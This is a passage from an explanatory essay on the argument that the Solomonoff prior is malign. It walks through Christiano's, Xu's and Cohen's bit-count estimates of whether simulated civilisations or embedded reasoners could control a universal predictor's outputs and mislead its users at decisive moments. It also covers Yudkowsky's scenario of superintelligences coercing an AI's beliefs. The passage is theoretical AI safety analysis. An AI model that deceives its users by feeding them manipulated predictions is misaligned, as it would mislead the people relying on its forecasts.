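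A program can produce the reasoner without spelling it out directly. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a lawful universe takes very few bits to specify, as Conway's Game of Life suggests, and that agents with preferences will quite likely appear somewhere inside one.

This argument assumes that somebody uses M for important decisions. M can't be computed, so nobody can use it exactly, and a reasoner that expected no users would have little reason to spend resources on influencing M. One possible user is an AI system that reasons about M in the abstract and is naive enough to ignore the problem. Some reasoners might also try to influence M by mistake. This objection is weaker for a reasoner that a program encodes directly, because its goal can be to influence users of M, and it has unlimited time to look for them. Reasoners that evolved in a simulated world would have other uses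 for their resources.

### Where the fifty bits come from

Suppose the intended program for S has 400 bits. Some of them describe the laws of physics, and the rest specify the gauge's location. A program could read a stream of bits from an enormous number of other places, such as a patch of wall or a grain of sand, and the gauge's address has to distinguish it from all of them. Hardly any of these other streams affect anyone's decisions. The reasoner lists only those that do, so the index only has to distinguish the gauge from the other streams on the list.

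Christiano's illustration is that one string in a quadrillion is important to influence. The list is then shorter than the full set of strings by a factor of 10^15, and an index into it is shorter by

log₂(10^15) ≈ 49.8 bits.

In the example, the program needs an index of about 350 bits, while the intended program needs 400. The index is shorter because it only has to pick out one of the sequences that someone is predicting with the universal prior for an important decision. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update. The index still contains most of the information about which world and which gauge, but it omits the part of the address that separates important places from unimportant ones.

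Christiano describes the agent as sampling at random from the strings it wants to influence. In Solomonoff induction, this is equivalent to specifying a string by its index. If the agent uses 350 coin flips from the machine's input to choose a string, it picks any given string with probability 2^(−350), the same weight a 350-bit index would have.

Let R be the number of bits in the rest of the program, which consists of the reasoner, its goal and the search code. The program then has R + 350 bits, so it is shorter than the intended program only if R is less than 50. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, and a reasoner written in a familiar programming language would need far more. However, the quadrillion is only an illustration, and the length of a reasoner depends on the reference machine.

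The figure of 50 bits also assumes that important strings are, on average, no easier to describe than others. To drop this assumption, let p be the share of the prior weight that important strings would have if M contained no reasoners. Considering only these strings multiplies the weight of each by 1/p, which saves log₂(1/p) bits. If one string in a quadrillion is important, but important strings weigh a thousand times as much as the average, then p is 10^(−12) and the saving is about 40 bits. If users of M are rarer than Christiano's figure suggests, so that p is 10^(−18), the saving for an important string rises to about 60 bits. When users are rarer, the search therefore shortens the program more, but a reasoner has less to gain from imitating a string at all.

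In a stronger version of the argument, the reasoner narrows its list to a small number of prefixes, perhaps those whose users are easiest to influence. An index into a list of a thousand entries takes only 10 bits, which would leave room for a very large reasoner. This increases the weight on the listed prefixes, but it can't do so for all important prefixes at once, because the programs that search have a limited total weight. If they spread it over n important prefixes, the average prefix gets one n-th of it, and a program that concentrates on a thousand prefixes adds no weight to the rest. The water authority would face a program with a 10-bit index only if its gauge were among the thousand best targets in all the worlds that the reasoner considers.

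### Does the program have to specify its target anyway?

The most direct objection is that the search saves no bits. To deceive the water authority, a program has to single out the authority's observation prefix as its target. If S is the correct continuation of that prefix, singling out the prefix should take about as many bits as specifying S. The deceptive program also has to specify an agent that can plan a deception, which looks complicated. It would therefore contain all the information needed for S plus the agent, so S′ would never come close to S in probability.

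Christiano replied to both parts of this. He argued that, instead of specifying agency directly, a program can specify a world in which life develops. The intended hypothesis also has to describe a world that can support life, so that part of the length cancels when the two are compared. For the target, he gave the quadrillion example, in which a program that has already specified an agent needs only enough extra bits to choose among the strings the agent wants to influence.

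The second reply answers the objection as stated, because describing the target by its place in the reasoner's list can be shorter than describing it from scratch. But this saves at most log₂(1/p) bits, and the agent's overhead must not exceed this saving. The objection can therefore be restated as the claim that R is larger than the saving.

The objector then argued that if predicting S is far more useful than its complexity would suggest, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should provide a natural way to compute S. A program could use this shortcut without including an agent that decides whether to tell the truth. On this view, the reasoner has no description-length advantage over an honest program, since anything that makes S easy for an agent to find also makes it easy to specify honestly.

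The shortcut relies on the property that people's predictions about S, made using a universal prior P, are very important. Christiano asked how many bits it would take to specify this property. Part of the difficulty is that P depends on the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter call the choice of machine a big open question to which they see no answer. A program that spells out one particular P would need bits to specify the machine, and Christiano thought that this alone would make the definition too long. The program would do better to refer to whichever universal prior people actually use in the world that contains S.

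He thought it possible but relatively unlikely that even this definition would take fewer bits than the alternative available to a simulated civilisation. In that alternative, the program points to an arbitrary feature of a rich universe that living things can control, and needs a few more bits because they choose to control only a fraction of such features. This comparison concerns reasoners that arise in a simulation. A program that encodes its reasoner directly, with the goal of influencing users of M, has to define those users too, so the length of the definition becomes part of R.

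The objector next suggested that the program doesn't need to represent importance, because important sequences come from simple processes. On this view, a process that takes many bits to specify occurs rarely, so predicting it is seldom useful. Christiano rejected this with the example of a camera that a robot uses to make decisions. The camera's location is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important, so a predictor that weights places by importance already has an advantage of about log₂(10^15) bits over one that doesn't.

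The camera is a good counterexample to the claim that important sequences have short descriptions in terms of physics alone. Some useful sequences, such as the motion of a planet, are simple to specify, but most sequences on which people base decisions are not. A defender of the objection could still reply that "the camera on which an important decision depends" is a description, and possibly a short one. An honest program could use it to make the same restriction as the reasoner and then print the truth, which would cancel the reasoner's advantage. Christiano accepted something close to this argument. He agreed that important things are simple in some sense, and said that the intended hypothesis would need to incorporate the anthropic update and similar steps to have any chance of competing with the consequentialists.

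By this point the two sides agreed about the structure of the problem. Christiano had said that the outcome depends entirely on additive constants, especially the length of the shortest way to pick out important strings, and that they might now disagree only about how simple "simple" is. The objector answered that the point was now clear. Neither gave a figure for R or for the length of a definition of importance. The invariance theorem does not settle the matter, because its constant can easily exceed 50 bits.

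### Dominating S′ and rivalling S

The premise and conclusion at the start of this section compare a program that searches with other programs that print the same false sequence, S′. Whether M makes a bad prediction depends instead on how the searching program compares with the intended program for S. The searching program can be shorter than the other programs that print S′ and still be longer than the intended program.

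The claims are far apart in the earlier example. The intended program for S is 400 bits long. The shortest program for S′ without a reasoner copies the intended program, departs from it at a patternless step near one million, and stores 100 bits of invented readings, for a total of about 529 bits, ignoring constants. The searching program is R + 350 bits long.

| R | Length of the searching program | Odds against the reasoner-free program for S′ | Odds against the intended program for S |
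|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 380 bits | 2^149 to 1 | 2^20 to 1 |
| 90 bits | 440 bits | 2^89 to 1 | 1 to 2^40 |
| 200 bits | 550 bits | 1 to 2^21 | 1 to 2^150 |

With R = 90, the premise holds by a wide margin, and almost all of the weight of S′ comes from the program that contains the reasoner. But the intended program for S has about a trillion times the weight of that program, so M predicts correctly at the point where S′ departs from S. Most of the probability that M still gives to a wrong symbol at that step comes from programs without the reasoner. A program that copies S but prints a single false symbol there is about 429 bits long, which gives it 2,048 times the weight of the program with the reasoner. The reasoner's advantage was in producing the 100 bits of invented readings, which the copying program doesn't need.

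Hutter's lower limit, from the previous section, guarantees some probability for a false symbol at every step, so a reasoner that adds much less than that hardly changes M's prediction. For someone who relies on these predictions, it therefore seems too strong to hold, as one view does, that any influence of reasoners on the prior is a cause for concern, whether or not S′ becomes more likely than S.

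The claim in the first row, where R is smaller than the saving, is the one that would matter to the water authority. Christiano tries to establish this stronger claim by arguing that civilisations in simulated worlds bring the probability of S′ close to that of S for a wide class of sequences, including camera feeds. Showing that some strings satisfy the premise isn't enough to establish that claim.

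Even in this unfavourable case, the damage is limited. If all the searching programs use the same list, their values of R are lengths of self-delimiting descriptions, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^(−R) sum to at most 1. Together, the programs can then outweigh the intended program by at most the saving, a factor of 10^15 in Christiano's example. If they all depart at the same step, M loses at most about 50 bits there. Programs with different goals may well depart at different steps, and each departure eliminates the programs that make it. But a 50-bit loss means that M gave the true symbol a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so the limit offers little protection if the failed prediction is the one that opens the sluices.

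A program that searches need not print S′. Some goals are best served by accurate predictions, and a reasoner with such a goal would raise the probability of S. Nobody knows how the weight divides between reasoners that favor S and those that favor S′. If reasoners hold nearly all the weight behind a prefix, M's prediction depends on this division and hardly at all on the natural length of S. A prior is malign if agents inside its hypotheses control its predictions in important cases, even if those agents predict accurately.

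Suppose the searching programs together weigh 1,000 times as much as the intended program. If programs that print the true next symbol hold 90 per cent of the searching programs' weight, M gives that symbol a probability of about 90 per cent. If they hold only 10 per cent, the probability is 10.1 per cent. Making the intended program one bit shorter, which doubles its weight, would raise the latter probability to 10.2 per cent.

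## A simulated civilisation that writes the predicted sequence

The search program in the previous section has to describe its reasoner, and the description may take more bits than the search saves. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described a program that specifies a world with simple physics, runs it for a very long time, and prints bits read from one place in it. The program includes no description of a reasoner, but if life appears in that world, spreads, and works out where the program is reading, the inhabitants can decide what it prints. Christiano thinks such programs probably hold the largest part of M's weight, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses M for an important decision. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) fills in the steps with examples.

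### Why a detour can be shorter

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain how the shortest description of a camera feed could involve simulating an alien civilisation. In python^10, one has to type every letter of a command ten times in a row. Letters inside quotation marks are exempt, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. A program with 200 letters of commands therefore takes 2,000 letters if written directly, but only about 240 with exec: 40 for exec and 200 for the ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 uses exec. If python^10 had a security feature that ordinary Python lacks, all those programs would bypass it.

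Xu then considers how a program might predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Running time doesn't affect M, so simulating the universe may take the shortest program, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than any room is in now. But the program still needs a long description of where the person is in that universe. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and announce what the person types. If that universe is simpler than ours and the announcement is easy to find, this program is shorter still. The other universe plays the same role as exec, except that its inhabitants may have reasons to change the output.

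### From simple physics to a false prediction

The program must first specify a world. In Conway's Game of Life, the world is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. These rules fit into a few bytes, yet they can produce patterns as complicated as any computer. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can produce physics rich enough for life.

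Evolution needs little more than copying with errors, so it may well occur in many such worlds. Goal-directed life tends to expand, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources. If a world is hospitable, goal-directed life will control much of it late in its history.

Some of these inhabitants eventually discover the complete laws of their world and notice how short they are. In a story by Christiano, a civilisation finds that its physics amounts to a Turing machine with 22 states. Its inhabitants don't consider Turing machines an especially natural idea, but they have studied simulated histories of many other civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. They take this as a clue, though not proof, that their world matters mainly as a term in somebody's prior. This can be true even if nobody runs their program,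 because M includes it anyway, and people or machines that reason about M may take it into account.

The program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading bits out of its world. In the Game of Life, the rule might sample one cell at regular intervals, check whether a certain pattern is present in a region, or report whether the number of live cells is odd. The inhabitants aren't told which rule applies, so they rank the possible rules by length and write their message where the shortest controllable ones would read it. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron, but the rule is so long that doing this would gain us almost nothing. Inhabitants of a Game of Life world would do better to use the cells that were live at the start,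 because a short rule can refer to them.

They can also write the same message in many places. If 1,024 different rules of 25 bits would all read it, the programs with those rules have as much weight together as one program with a 15-bit rule. (Cohen disputes this step, since the inhabitants never see the output and so have no evidence about how it depends on them.)

To choose what to write, the inhabitants next look for important users of a universal prior, as the reasoner in the previous section did. Christiano, quoted in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that they want places where the local version of the prior puts "a lot of mass on the particular universe that we are living in". The length of their world's program depends on the reference machine, and different users of M will have chosen different machines. The inhabitants can't change this length on any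 machine, but they can ignore every user on whose machine it is long. They then pick one of the remaining places at random, favouring those where they have more to gain, and write the observations that the predictor there will receive.

Xu considers defending against this selection by making the reference machine depend on precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. A civilisation would then be unable to tell in advance whether its world has a short description on that machine. The defence fails if some civilisations can simulate the history with little computation, or if civilisations in different worlds coordinate.

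The inhabitants write true observations until a false one would serve them better. Against a copy-then-depart program, one can object that deleting the departure would leave a shorter honest program. That objection fails here because the program contains no instruction to depart and no departure time. Christiano compared it to the claim that a program for the universe must be longer than a program for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997.

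Christiano also argues that observations will not, on average, lower these programs' share of M's weight. Let q be the distribution of the sequences that important users of M receive. Averaged over those users, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than q. If the inhabitants draw what they write from q, the expected logarithm of their share therefore cannot fall as observations come in. This holds only on average over all important users, so their share could still fall for a particular camera. The argument also assumes that the inhabitants know q.

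Even if only one civilisation in a thousand would choose to write the predicted sequence, that choice adds only log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, to the description length, because the random bits in a program's input can decide how a world's history goes. Xu argues that civilisations with opposite goals may not cancel each other out, because on any given machine one simple world may outweigh all its rivals, and the rivals may not care about the same decisions. Even a hundred civilisations of equal weight could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a hundredth of the gains in expectation.

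A related worry is older than Christiano's post. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, imagines a distant superintelligence that simulates very many copies of an AI like ours. If our AI cannot distinguish itself from the copies, it will conclude that it is probably one of them. The simulator then decides what is true in the AI's most probable environment, including who the AI's programmers are and what they want. The article credits Rolf Nelson with a less general version, posted to a mailing list in 2007, and Christiano commented on the Arbital page that the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it. Yudkowsky's version depends on the number of copies, because the AI treats itself as equally likely to be any of them. In M, by contrast, extra copies add weight only insofar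 as they make the sequence easier for an output rule to find.

### Reading a camera and reading a signal

Suppose our physics were the Game of Life. A camera's recording would be stored on a hard drive, and the drive would be an enormous arrangement of cells moving across the grid. To print the recording, a program would have to find the drive, follow it as it moves, distinguish the magnetised spots from everything around them, and translate them into 0s and 1s. The rule for updating cells doesn't specify how to do any of this. The camera's designers built it for human users and had no reason to make the recording easy to extract for a program that simulates the world from outside.

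A civilisation that wants such a program to read its message can control one cell so that its states at successive sampling times spell out the camera's recording, with live for 1 and dead for 0. The output rule then consists of a position and an interval. The civilisation's own computers find the camera and decode its signal, and M has no penalty for computation.

The simplest rule of this type samples the cell at every tick, but Xu doubts that any machine inside the Game of Life could set a cell at will that quickly. The inhabitants can work out the whole message beforehand and then only have to play it back. If the physics of their world makes even this impossible, they have to use the simplest channel they can control, which takes more bits to specify.

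Christiano thinks the signal has a huge advantage over the camera. A civilisation that understands its physics can also build cameras and hard drives, so it can use the rules that read them or choose from many simpler ones. He sees two small advantages for the camera. It appears earlier in history, and its world contains less that a rule could read by mistake. These advantages would matter more for a rule that searches for its source, such as one that reads the first object to record light at regular intervals, because the camera's early appearance would then keep the rule short.

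### When to start reading

The simplest output rules start at the first tick, long before there is any life. A program with such a rule prints whatever its cell does in the lifeless world, and is ruled out almost immediately because its output doesn't match the camera's recording. A civilisation can only use a rule that starts later, and specifying the delay seems to require bits.

The intended program also has to specify when its output starts. Suppose both programs count time in hundredths of a second. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^19 such units, and nobody chose the moment the camera went into operation for its simplicity. By Hutter's formula for the description length of a number, specifying this moment takes about 65.2 + 12.1 = 77.3 bits. A civilisation could choose to start at unit 2^66, when the universe is about 23 billion years old. The program then has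 to store only the exponent 66, which takes 11.2 bits plus a small constant. The later start time therefore takes about 66 fewer bits to specify. Xu notes more generally that a rule that starts at some large number need not be much longer than one that starts at 0.

A rule can also work without a start time. It can read one place until a certain trigger sequence appears, then print everything that follows. This lets the inhabitants study M for as long as they need before writing the trigger.

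The trigger must not appear by accident before the inhabitants are ready. If the place produces n bits that look like coin flips while they prepare, a given pattern of k bits will probably appear too early unless k is larger than log₂ n. Storing an arbitrary pattern of that length takes about as many bits as storing an arbitrary start time. But a long pattern can have a short description. "A thousand 1s" takes few bits to specify, and coin flips produce such a run only after about 2^1001 steps on average. Simple patterns work less well in places where the natural activity is regular. In the Game of Life, for example, a row of three live cells switches between horizontal and vertical forever, so a trigger of alternating live and dead states could easily go off by itself.

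The intended program could also use a trigger, but it would have to rely on a simple pattern that happened to precede the camera's first frame and appeared nowhere else, because nobody arranged for one to be there.

### The two costs side by side

The intended program specifies the physics of our world (P bits), the camera's place (A), the time at which to start reading (T) and the way to decode the camera's signal (D). The other program specifies the physics of the civilisation's world (P′), an output channel that the inhabitants can control, including when to start (O), their decision to act (W), and their choice of our camera as the target (G). Leaving constants aside, the civilisation's program is shorter if

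P′ + O + W + G < P + A + T + D.

| Intended program | Bits | Program with a civilisation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, physics of our world | 100 | P′, physics of its world | 100 |
| A, the camera's place | 288 | O, a controllable output channel | 25 |
| T, the start time | 77 | W, the decision to act | 10 |
| D, decoding the signal | 35 | G, the choice of target | G |
| Total | 500 | Total | 135 + G |

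Only A and T are calculated, and the other figures are invented. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^86 cubic centimetres, so a program that numbers every cubic centimetre needs about 288 bits to specify the one containing the camera's sensor. A cleverer description would be shorter, but there are a great many places and the laws of physics do not single out this one. The address is therefore the largest item. One of the argument's critics agreed that finding the channel accounts for nearly all of the intended program's length.

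If the two worlds are about equally simple, P and P′ cancel, which leaves the comparison between O + W + G and A + T + D. With the figures in the table, the civilisation's program is shorter if G is below 365 bits.

G includes much of A, because the inhabitants have to write the sequence from our particular camera. G also has to pick out our world from all the others they consider. G omits the part of the address that separates important sequences from unimportant ones, which is the saving described in the previous section. It also omits the bits for any difficulty in specifying a camera's output that is common to all cameras. The inhabitants choose from a list of predictors, so they need no extra bits to specify that the output is the sensor's voltage rather than its temperature.

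Estimates of G can vary widely. If the inhabitants choose evenly among N predictions, then G = log₂ N, so 365 bits are enough for a list of nearly 10^110 predictions, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. Christiano therefore expects G to be rather small. But his illustration, in which one string in a quadrillion is important, saves only 50 of the 500 bits. G would then be 450 bits, and the civilisation's program would be 85 bits longer than the intended one. The illustration probably understates the saving, since hardly any of the possible 500-bit programs read a camera at all. As before, an honest program might be able to make the same saving.

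Xu tries to count P′ and O directly. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte version, allows 8 bytes for an eight-by-eight starting pattern, and adds at most 2 bytes for a rule that samples one cell at long intervals. The total is at most 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a world with goal-directed life.

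The starting pattern is the least certain of these items. A pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and one of 12 can copy itself in HighLife, a variant with slightly different rules, but we can't infer from either fact how large a pattern must be for intelligence to evolve from it. The conclusion is also limited by the choice of the 6-byte version of the rules, which Xu justifies by saying that a civilisation can concentrate on users whose reference machine suits its world. If a user's machine needs 96 bytes for the same rules, P′ grows by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is more than the length of the whole intended program in the table.

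Xu compares this length with roughly a million bytes of observations, the amount M might need before anyone could tell that a particular important decision depends on it. The odds depend on the length of the intended program, which can be short even if the observations are long, so there may be less room for a civilisation than the million bytes seem to leave. Both programs have to account for the same observations, and any noise in them adds the same length to both. Xu concedes that this part of the reasoning may be backwards.

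### Awkward channels and expensive simulations

Another critic gave Christiano several admittedly weak reasons for giving these programs less weight. One was that the output channel is unnatural. Most simple rules for reading bits out of a world start at the beginning of time or read from places that no civilisation can reach, so the inhabitants need a complicated rule. Christiano replied that the camera's rule is just as unnatural, and that only the difference between the two matters.

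The critic accepted this but pointed out that it only makes the two programs equal, whereas Christiano's argument needs the civilisation to have an advantage. Christiano named three advantages. The inhabitants can look for the least awkward channel, select users whose reference machine favours the simulated world, and concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define importance.

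The critic had the same doubt about input channels. A program that predicts what an agent will observe also has to take in the agent's actions. Christiano had thought less about this case but expected the same answer. Needing input makes the inhabitants' work harder, since they can't write out a whole sequence in advance if later observations depend on what the agent does.

The critic's other main worry was the amount of computation required. The inhabitants must simulate all kinds of worlds to find the users of M, and may have to simulate their own world to find a good channel. In return they get a little influence over someone's beliefs, and they share that influence with many rivals. They might prefer to use their computers for something they value directly, such as running happy simulated copies of themselves.

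Christiano answered that the civilisations need to do the computation only once and can then send the result through many channels. It also matters little if most civilisations decide that this takes too many resources. If nine in ten give up, the rest have only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits less weight than the whole group had. On competition between civilisations, he argued that if few try to influence M, each gains a lot, which attracts more. If so many try that the gains become small, then civilisations already control M and the critic has conceded the point. This reasoning assumes that influence is worth the resources it takes while there are still few rivals. If finding the users takes more resources than all their decisions are worth, no civilisation starts and M stays benign.

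Christiano took one difficulty more seriously. Predicting a camera's output well may depend on the exact course of history, and simulating that may take a great deal of computation. He accepted that M might therefore be benign once it has received real data. He did not think this would protect an AI that only reasons about M, because such an AI can't check whether a simulated history is exact any better than the simulators can.

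*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that some of the necessary computations may be impossible. M is uncomputable, so the inhabitants can only simulate worlds in which people use a computable substitute for it. The inhabitants' behaviour affects M but may not affect the substitute. If the substitute does include their world, then to find out what its user will do, they have to simulate a predictor that simulates their own world, including their simulation of the predictor, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so the inhabitants write each bit to their channel long before the simulated predictor reads it, and by then they can no longer change it.

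A commenter replied that people often influence processes they could never simulate. For example, an expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The inhabitants could likewise predict a user of M by general reasoning, without running the slow simulation.

This is a fair answer if the civilisation only needs to know roughly what the user wants and fears, but imitating a camera takes much more precision. Suppose the civilisation's general reasoning predicts the camera's output with an extra log loss of only 0.01 bits per symbol compared with the intended program. The civilisation's program then falls 100 bits behind after 10,000 symbols, which a camera produces in a fraction of a second.

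## Cohen's and Christiano's estimates of the costs in bits

Most of the figures in the last comparison were illustrative. About five years after Christiano's post, Cohen published a response arguing that programs containing civilisations do not make up most of M. He began by doubting that the inhabitants could control an output channel at all. In the comments on the response, he and Christiano gradually expressed this doubt and several others in bits.

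### A tape that the inhabitants cannot read

Cohen treats each program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The machine reads random bits from an input tape, computes on its work tapes, and writes to an output tape that it cannot read. M is a mixture of such machines. Cohen measures a machine's simplicity by its number of internal states. The machines with n states equally share a total weight of 6/(π²n²), and these totals sum to 1 over all n.

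A simulated world exists on the work tapes. Its inhabitants can discover how the work tapes change, because those changes are their physics. But the output tape never affects the work tapes, so they cannot find out by experiment what the machine has written or which events make it write.

A machine with 10 states, two work tapes and one input tape, all using 0s and 1s, needs an output instruction for every combination of a state and the three symbols it is reading, which makes 10 × 2³ = 80 instructions. Each instruction is to write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. There are 3^80 possible lists of instructions, so a random guess is right with probability about 2^(−127). Cohen argued that intelligence can't improve these odds, because the list is independent of everything the inhabitants observe. For example, discovering that state 7 is central to how their world works would give them no evidence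 that the machine writes anything in that state.

He thought that a special-looking place might even be a bad guess. The inhabitants' efforts matter only if their machine has a large share of the weight. If it only printed what happens at one simple spot, a much simpler machine could probably print the same symbols and would have the larger share. So they should expect the output to depend on the complicated parts of their world, such as their society, which are hard to change. An eccentric one in a thousand who cares about M could not influence the output by acting unnoticed in one place, and the other 999 would have their own views about how society should develop.

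Christiano replied that the camera is just another output rule, and that none of the 3^80 lists prints a camera's recording because that takes many additional states. He argued that the comparison should cover all the ways of extending a world's physics into a program that prints something. Most of these extensions print garbage, a tiny fraction print what one particular camera records, and another tiny fraction print something that a civilisation can control. Christiano had very little doubt that the controllable fraction is far larger than the camera fraction, because he thinks a deliberate signal is much easier to read than a camera.

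The inhabitants could also send several signals, each suited to different output rules. They could stage particle collisions at energies that nature never reaches, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same sequence. A rule that prints the highest-energy events in the universe, for example, would print the collisions. Christiano also rejected the claim that simple places are no more likely than others to be the source. He argued that more machines print from simple places than from complicated ones.

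### What the inhabitants can do without knowing the code

Cohen then sharpened the objection by arguing that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally weighted machine writes a 0 there. Suppose the inhabitants value a 1 as the next output symbol at 100 and a 0 at nothing. By symmetry, all their actions seem to have the same expected value, so they have no reason to prefer any of them.

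Christiano disagreed, because M's users have already seen some symbols. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the inhabitants want M to predict a 1 next. They send 01101 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that decodes the photons as they intended prints 01101. A machine with the opposite code prints 10010, which contradicts the camera at the first symbol, so it has no weight left when M predicts the fifth. Every surviving machine that reads the photons predicts a 1. The inhabitants lose half their weight, or one bit, because they don't know which code a machine will use. The intended program loses the same bit, because a machine can also read the camera with 0 and 1 swapped.

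Cohen accepted this for inhabitants who know that their machine has printed the camera's symbols so far, and asked about those who don't know. Christiano answered that they don't need to regard any single machine as theirs, because their world occurs in infinitely many machines with different output rules, and they only want those machines, taken together, to put more weight on 01101. Cohen later conceded part of the point. He agreed that if inhabitants write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the output is more likely to contain that string, because the output is probably simple relative to the world. He still thought that this gave them very little control and that the control was very imprecise.

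Christiano seems to be right that the write-only tape doesn't make control impossible. It prevents the inhabitants from learning whether they succeeded, but they can raise a sequence's weight without knowing whether they did. Cohen's objection then becomes a claim about how many bits a correct guess requires, and it reappears in that form in his estimates.

### An honest program that makes the same selection

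The civilisation's great advantage over the intended program is the anthropic update, the restriction to important predictions. M doesn't make this restriction by itself. Wyeth (2025) notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that M has no built-in bias towards worlds in which a predictor is computing it. Some program therefore has to use bits to specify the restriction, and Cohen argued that this program doesn't need to contain any inhabitants.

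His direct program searches possible worlds for decision-makers who rely on a universal prior, and prints one of the data streams they receive. It chooses each stream with probability proportional to the stream's weight in the universal prior. Because it prints what the decision-makers really observe, it never departs from the true data.

Christiano doubted that such a program could be short, again because it has to define the universal prior. He thought even a simple interpreter for a programming language, written in that language, takes far more bits than the simplest worlds one can describe in it. Cohen replied that this overhead applies to civilisations too. He argued that advanced inhabitants live only in worlds that can support computers, so worlds that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life.

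This reply seems incomplete, because a world that can carry out a particular computation won't necessarily do so. Its inhabitants would run it because it serves their goals, and without such inhabitants the program needs bits to start the computation. Cohen acknowledged that intuitions on this point can reasonably vary.

If the direct program is short, it changes which bits matter. Let G again be the number of bits needed to choose our camera from all the important predictions. A civilisation has to make this choice when it decides what to write. The direct program also has to make it, because it prints only one of the streams that it finds. So the comparison is between

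(bits for a civilisation that makes the selection) + G and (bits for the direct program) + G,

and G cancels. It no longer matters how many important predictions there are. The camera's address, which was the largest item in the intended program, doesn't appear at all.

In the earlier illustration, the intended program was 500 bits long and the civilisation's program was 135 + G bits. If G is 300, the civilisation's program is 65 bits shorter than the intended one. But a direct program of 30 + 300 bits would be 105 bits shorter than the civilisation's, and M would predict correctly when the civilisation departs from the truth.

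A civilisation could reduce its own G by targeting fewer predictions. Cohen answered that if it saves 7 bits this way, it targets fewer than one in a hundred of the important predictions, and ours is probably not among them. Some civilisations in other worlds will target ours, but only about 1 per cent of them, which adds the 7 bits back. The same happens if a civilisation uses knowledge of its own world to search only among similar worlds. It saves bits on the choice of target, but the program needs as many extra bits to specify that the civilisation arose in a world like ours.

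Christiano concluded that the outcome is close to all or nothing. If a random program is more likely to print from a channel that civilisations control than to pick out an important prediction directly, civilisations control every important prediction. Otherwise they might control a few predictions by concentrating on them, but only a tiny fraction unless the two probabilities were very close.

### Cohen's figures

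Cohen eventually gave a range for the number of bits each step costs. Each range is a 50 per cent interval for the estimate he would have reached after thinking alone for an hour and writing up his reasons.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The machine's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They make good guesses about an output they can control | 40, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 |
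| They decide to output the anthropically updated prior | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to depart from the truth | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the civilisation | 96, later 81 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On the first set of figures, the deceptive civilisation needs 66 more bits than the direct program, so the odds against it are 2^66 to 1, or about 70 billion billion to 1. On the revised set, the gap is 51 bits and the odds are 2^51 to 1, or about 2 quadrillion to 1. On the revised figures, a program without any agent would be a bigger source of error than the civilisation. A copy of the direct program that departs at a patternless step near one million needs about 30 + 29 = 59 bits, ignoring constants, so it has about four million times the weight of the departing civilisations.

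Cohen described the ranges as fairly correlated, which affects the comparison. The revised ranges for the civilisation add up to between 44 and 187 bits. If all the estimates are too high or too low together, the direct program needs fewer bits either way (18 against 44, or 100 against 187). If the errors go in opposite directions, the civilisation could need 44 bits and the direct program 100, a difference of 56 bits in the civilisation's favour. The intervals also have only a 50 per cent chance of containing the estimates Cohen would have reached after more thought.

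The two men hardly disagree about the emergence of consequentialists, for which Christiano expects two to four states to be enough. A machine with one tape and two symbols needs two instructions per state, each of which names a symbol to write, a direction and a next state. This comes to 12 bits for two states and 32 for four, so Cohen's 18 lies between them. By the same count, the 22-state machine in Christiano's story would need about 284 bits, and a civilisation in that world would have no chance against a direct program of 30 bits. (Christiano offered the story as an illustration and didn't think it particularly realistic.)

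Cohen assigned 18 bits to a late start because he expects most simple machines to begin writing long before life appears. This hardly disadvantages the civilisation relative to the intended program, since both have to specify a start. The direct program starts wherever its data stream starts and doesn't have to store a time, so all 18 bits count against the civilisation when the two are compared.

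The 40-bit item for good guesses developed from the write-only tape. Christiano asked whether it meant the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources, and Cohen said that he would have put some versions of that at only 1 or 5 bits. But the machine also has to read the channel in the way the inhabitants expect. Cohen reduced the item to 25 bits after thinking of it as a successfully controlled channel.

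In his original post, Christiano gave an overall estimate without going through the steps in this way. He suggested that civilisations might have a weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion, excluding the cases where M does nothing interesting. That corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. Cohen's revised figures for everything before the decision to depart add up to 76 bits. If the direct program takes 30 bits, Christiano's estimate would put civilisations between level with it and 10 bits ahead. Neither had a program whose length he could count. Christiano's confidence rests on how easily deliberate signals fit simple output rules, and Cohen's on how many things have to go right before anyone sends such a signal.

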